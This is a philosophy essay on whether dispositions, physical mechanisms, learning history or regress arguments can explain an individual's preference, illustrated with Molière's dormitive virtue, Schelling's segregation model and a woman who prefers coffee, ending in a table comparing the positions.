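In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud and admit him. His answer only restates what it was meant to explain, and we may be doing the same if we say that Ruth orders coffee because she has a disposition to order coffee.

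Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, collects philosophers' complaints about such answers. Joseph Glanvill, a contemporary of Molière, called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke wrote that people who explain digestion by a digestive faculty say only that something able to digest does it. Taylor finds a dilemma behind many of the complaints. If the dormitive virtue is just the fact that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the explanation is circular. If it is something more, nobody has told us what it is, and we have no evidence for it apart from the sleep.

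The same dilemma applies to a disposition to order coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions points out that a fragile thing may never break, and Ruth could likewise have her disposition without ever ordering coffee. So someone who grounds Ruth's preference in her dispositions can reject step 1, but then faces the other half of the dilemma and has to say what a disposition is, if it isn't a pattern in behaviour.

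The candidate's answer has some content, because it gives us reason to study the opium and not the sleepers or their surroundings. If Laura falls asleep sooner than Sarah, it is useful to learn that Laura took something with a dormitive virtue and Sarah didn't. Similarly, saying that Ruth has a standing disposition to order coffee rules out other explanations of this morning's order, such as that the café had run out of tea, that she was buying the drink for a colleague, or that she picked at random. It also implies that the difference between her and Tom lies in the two of them and not in their circumstances.

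The answer places the cause of sleep in the opium but doesn't identify it. Taylor quotes Jennifer McKitrick's fuller account, in which opium contains alkaloids such as morphine that resemble substances the body makes. These alkaloids cause sleep by binding to receptors in the brain. That chemistry is the physical basis of opium's disposition to cause sleep.

A disposition is not the same as its basis, since other drugs also put people to sleep and many of them work differently. But once we know that morphine causes sleep by binding to receptors, it isn't clear what is left for the dormitive virtue to cause. Taylor answers that a successful explanation must report something that the fact to be explained depends on, and that this must be the kind of dependence that matters in the context. Doctors usually want a mechanism they can interfere with, so the candidate's answer would be a bad one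 in a clinic even if it were true. "She likes coffee" is a good answer to a friend wondering what to give Ruth for her birthday. It is not enough for someone who wants to know what her liking coffee consists in, because that requires knowing the basis.

### Explaining a town without explaining Ruth

Sometimes a disposition explains more than its basis would. Vredenburgh's example is a model of neighbourhoods that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal in each square. If the dogs' threshold is 40%, a dog stays put as long as at least 40% of its neighbours are dogs. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that would be true. The cats follow the same rule for cats. When the groups are about the same size and share a threshold, a threshold below one third leads to a random pattern, while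 one above a third leads to segregation, even if every one of the animals would be content to live in a minority.

This explanation isn't circular, because it uses dispositions to move to explain the segregated map, not the moves themselves. It also doesn't require us to know why anyone moves. In a real town, some residents might be racists, some might want a mixed neighbourhood in which their own group is at least 40% of the population, and some might just feel uneasy among strangers. The map would be the same whichever of these motives they had. Vredenburgh argues that a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference, as we leave out the colour of a bowling ball when we explain why it knocked over the pins. So an explanation that mentions only dispositions is better here than one that lists everybody's motives.

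A critic could object that we can't change a disposition without changing something else. Vredenburgh replies that an intervention only has to be logically possible, and suggests rewarding the animals for moving sooner, or implanting a new belief or desire. Each of these interventions changes the disposition by changing something in the animal that underlies it. The model therefore supports the claim that dispositions can explain things, but not the claim that nothing underlies them.

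She also concedes that a person's psychology usually explains that person's choice better, partly because the person's reasons can help explain choices among new options. The control claim is about one person, so the basis is what matters. We could explain why a town's cafés run out of coffee by ten o'clock without knowing why any customer drinks it, but that would not explain why Ruth drinks it.

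But the basis may be partly outside the agent. Herbert Simon described an ant that takes a crooked path home across a beach. The path is complicated because the beach is, while the ant may be following a very simple rule. A firm in a competitive market may likewise behave as though it prefers more profit because its creditors and rivals leave it no other way to survive. If someone ordered coffee only because all her colleagues did, we would have to describe the office as well as her brain to explain the pattern. Ruth, however, keeps her preference when she visits a new café, which is a good reason to look for its basis in her.

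### Asking "why?" again

Ruth tells a friend that she walks to a particular café because it makes better coffee, and that she wants better coffee because it tastes nicer. The friend then asks why she cares about the taste. David Hume gave a similar example in 1751, in which a man exercises because he wants to be healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. If preferences can be explained only by other preferences, the chain of explanations must stop at a basic preference, go on for ever, or return to an earlier link.

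If Ruth likes coffee, then it is true that she likes coffee, true that this is true, and so on. This endless chain is harmless because each new truth depends on the one before. In an endless chain of preferences, the dependence runs the other way, since Ruth's preference for coffee would depend on a second preference, that one on a third, and so on. Even if every preference in the chain were explained by the next, as a defender could say, that would not explain why Ruth has a chain that leads to coffee while Tom has one that leads to tea.

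An endless chain of preferences also seems too much for a finite brain to hold, unless a rule generates it. Ruth presumably believes that two is more than one, that three is more than one, and so on for every number, and she can believe all this because she has learned a rule. If a rule also generated her endless preferences, it would explain the whole chain, and the explanation would end with the rule.

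Loops are more familiar. For example, Ruth may like the café because of the coffee, and like the coffee partly because she drinks it in the café. Loops that take time are harmless too. If liking coffee makes Ruth drink it, and drinking it makes her like it more, then her liking for coffee on Monday helps cause her liking for it on Tuesday, but it never helps cause itself. Defining belief and preference jointly is not a loop either, because the finished definition uses neither term.

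Preferences might also support one another as reasons, as the answers in a crossword do. Someone could argue that a set of preferences is reasonable because its members fit together well, and that none of them has to come first. This may be a good account of what justifies preferences, but not of what grounds them. Tom's liking for tea and his liking for quiet afternoons at home could support each other as well as Ruth's preferences do, so coherence doesn't explain why Ruth has hers and Tom has his.

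The remaining possibility is that the chain of reasons stops. Aristotle thought it had to, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desires would be empty. Stopping also fits how people answer, since most of us run out of reasons after three or four questions. The objection is that stopping seems arbitrary. If Ruth can stop at the taste, it is hard to say why someone else can't stop at the colour of the cup, or at a saucer of mud.

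The objection is less serious than it looks, because a chain of preferences can end in a basic preference that still has another kind of explanation. Ruth may have nothing more to say about why she cares about the taste, while a neuroscientist can explain a great deal more.

### Whether an unexplained basic preference is a defect

A basic preference is one that no further preference explains, so the lack of that explanation can't be a defect. Being "unexplained" could be a defect only if some other kind of explanation is missing.

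If there is no reason for a preference, the answer depends on whether Quinn is right about radioman. Someone who thinks that a preference has to respond to something good will see a preference without a reason as defective, or won't count it as a preference. A subjectivist, who takes the other side of the Euthyphro question, will reply that reasons start from what we care about, so we should not expect to find a reason for caring in the first place.

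It would be stranger if the preference had no ground. Some philosophers think the most basic physical properties are dispositions with no further basis. If electric charge is one of them, an electron repels other electrons because it is in its nature to do so, and nothing further explains it. Taylor points out that explanations of this kind have the same form as the one Molière mocked, although many metaphysicians take them seriously. Perhaps, then, we could say that it is simply in Ruth's nature to prefer coffee.

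But Ruth is made of smaller parts, and an electron, as far as anyone knows, isn't. If her preference had no basis in those parts or in anything else about her, someone could match her atom for atom, share her history and surroundings, and still prefer tea. The experiments in which researchers shifted monkeys' choices with electric currents also suggest that preferences depend on what happens in the brain. So if a theory gives Ruth's preference for coffee no basis, the theory is defective, and we shouldn't conclude that her preference has none.

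A preference may also have a cause even if nobody can find a deeper ground for it. According to Loewer's defence, as Miller describes it in *Humean Scientific Explanation*, Humeans can explain a particular feature of the mosaic scientifically even if they can't give any further metaphysical explanation of it. In the same way, Ruth's childhood could explain how she came to like coffee, whatever her liking for it consists in.

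Once we have found a ground, someone can still ask why it amounts to a *preference*. If the ground is a set of connections in Ruth's brain that plays the role of a preference, we may need no further link between the two. Similarly, after chemists discovered that water is H2O, they did not have to find a further process that turns H2O into water.

We can also trace an explanation back too far. Taylor recalls a scene from the television comedy *Police Squad* in which a rock has come through a window and a detective asks where it is from. A scientist tells him how the Earth cooled from a molten mass and formed a crust. This is true, and the rock would not exist otherwise, but the detective wanted to know who threw it. We could likewise trace Ruth's preference back through the evolution of taste to the origin of life. Long before we got that far, we would reach facts that she shares with Tom,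 and these can't by themselves explain why they order different drinks.

### The positions compared

A proposed ground can explain Ruth's preference only if we can describe it without relying on that preference. Most of the positions meet this condition only with some qualification, and each of them leaves something unexplained:

| Position | Ground it cites | Does describing the ground already mention preference? | What it leaves unexplained | What would count against it |
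|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism about actual choices | What Ruth picks | No, unless we need her preferences to decide how to describe the options | Why the pattern holds for Ruth and not for Tom | Two people who make the same choices but have different preferences |
| Dispositions to choose | What Ruth would pick in each situation | No, with the same exception | What makes it true that she would pick these things | A state like radioman's, if it produces choices without being a preference |
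| Feature rules | Features of the states and how Ruth weighs them | Yes, because her weighing ranks combinations of features | Why she weighs the features as she does | Wrong predictions about new cases |
| Role in a theory of the agent | The state that plays the role of preference | No, because joint definition replaces the word with a variable | Which state plays the role, and how Ruth came to have it | Two very different states that play the role equally well |
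| Interpretivism | The facts about Ruth that make one interpretation best | No, if we can state the standards for a good interpretation without mentioning her preferences | Whose standards of reasonableness count | Two equally good interpretations that assign her opposite preferences |
| Mechanisms | A structure that represents the taste and steers her towards it | No, but we need the role of preference to know which structure to look for | Why that structure counts as a preference | An agent that clearly has preferences but no such structure, or changes to the structure that leave her choices alone |
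| Evolution and learning | The history that gave the taste control over her choices | No, unless we define reward as whatever she wants | Why she learned to respond to this feature when others went with it | A duplicate with no past who still prefers coffee |
| Response to goodness | The taste's being good, or seeming good to her | No if the taste really is good; yes if "seems good" only means that she is drawn to it | Why the same taste does not move Tom | A basic preference for something in which the agent sees nothing good |
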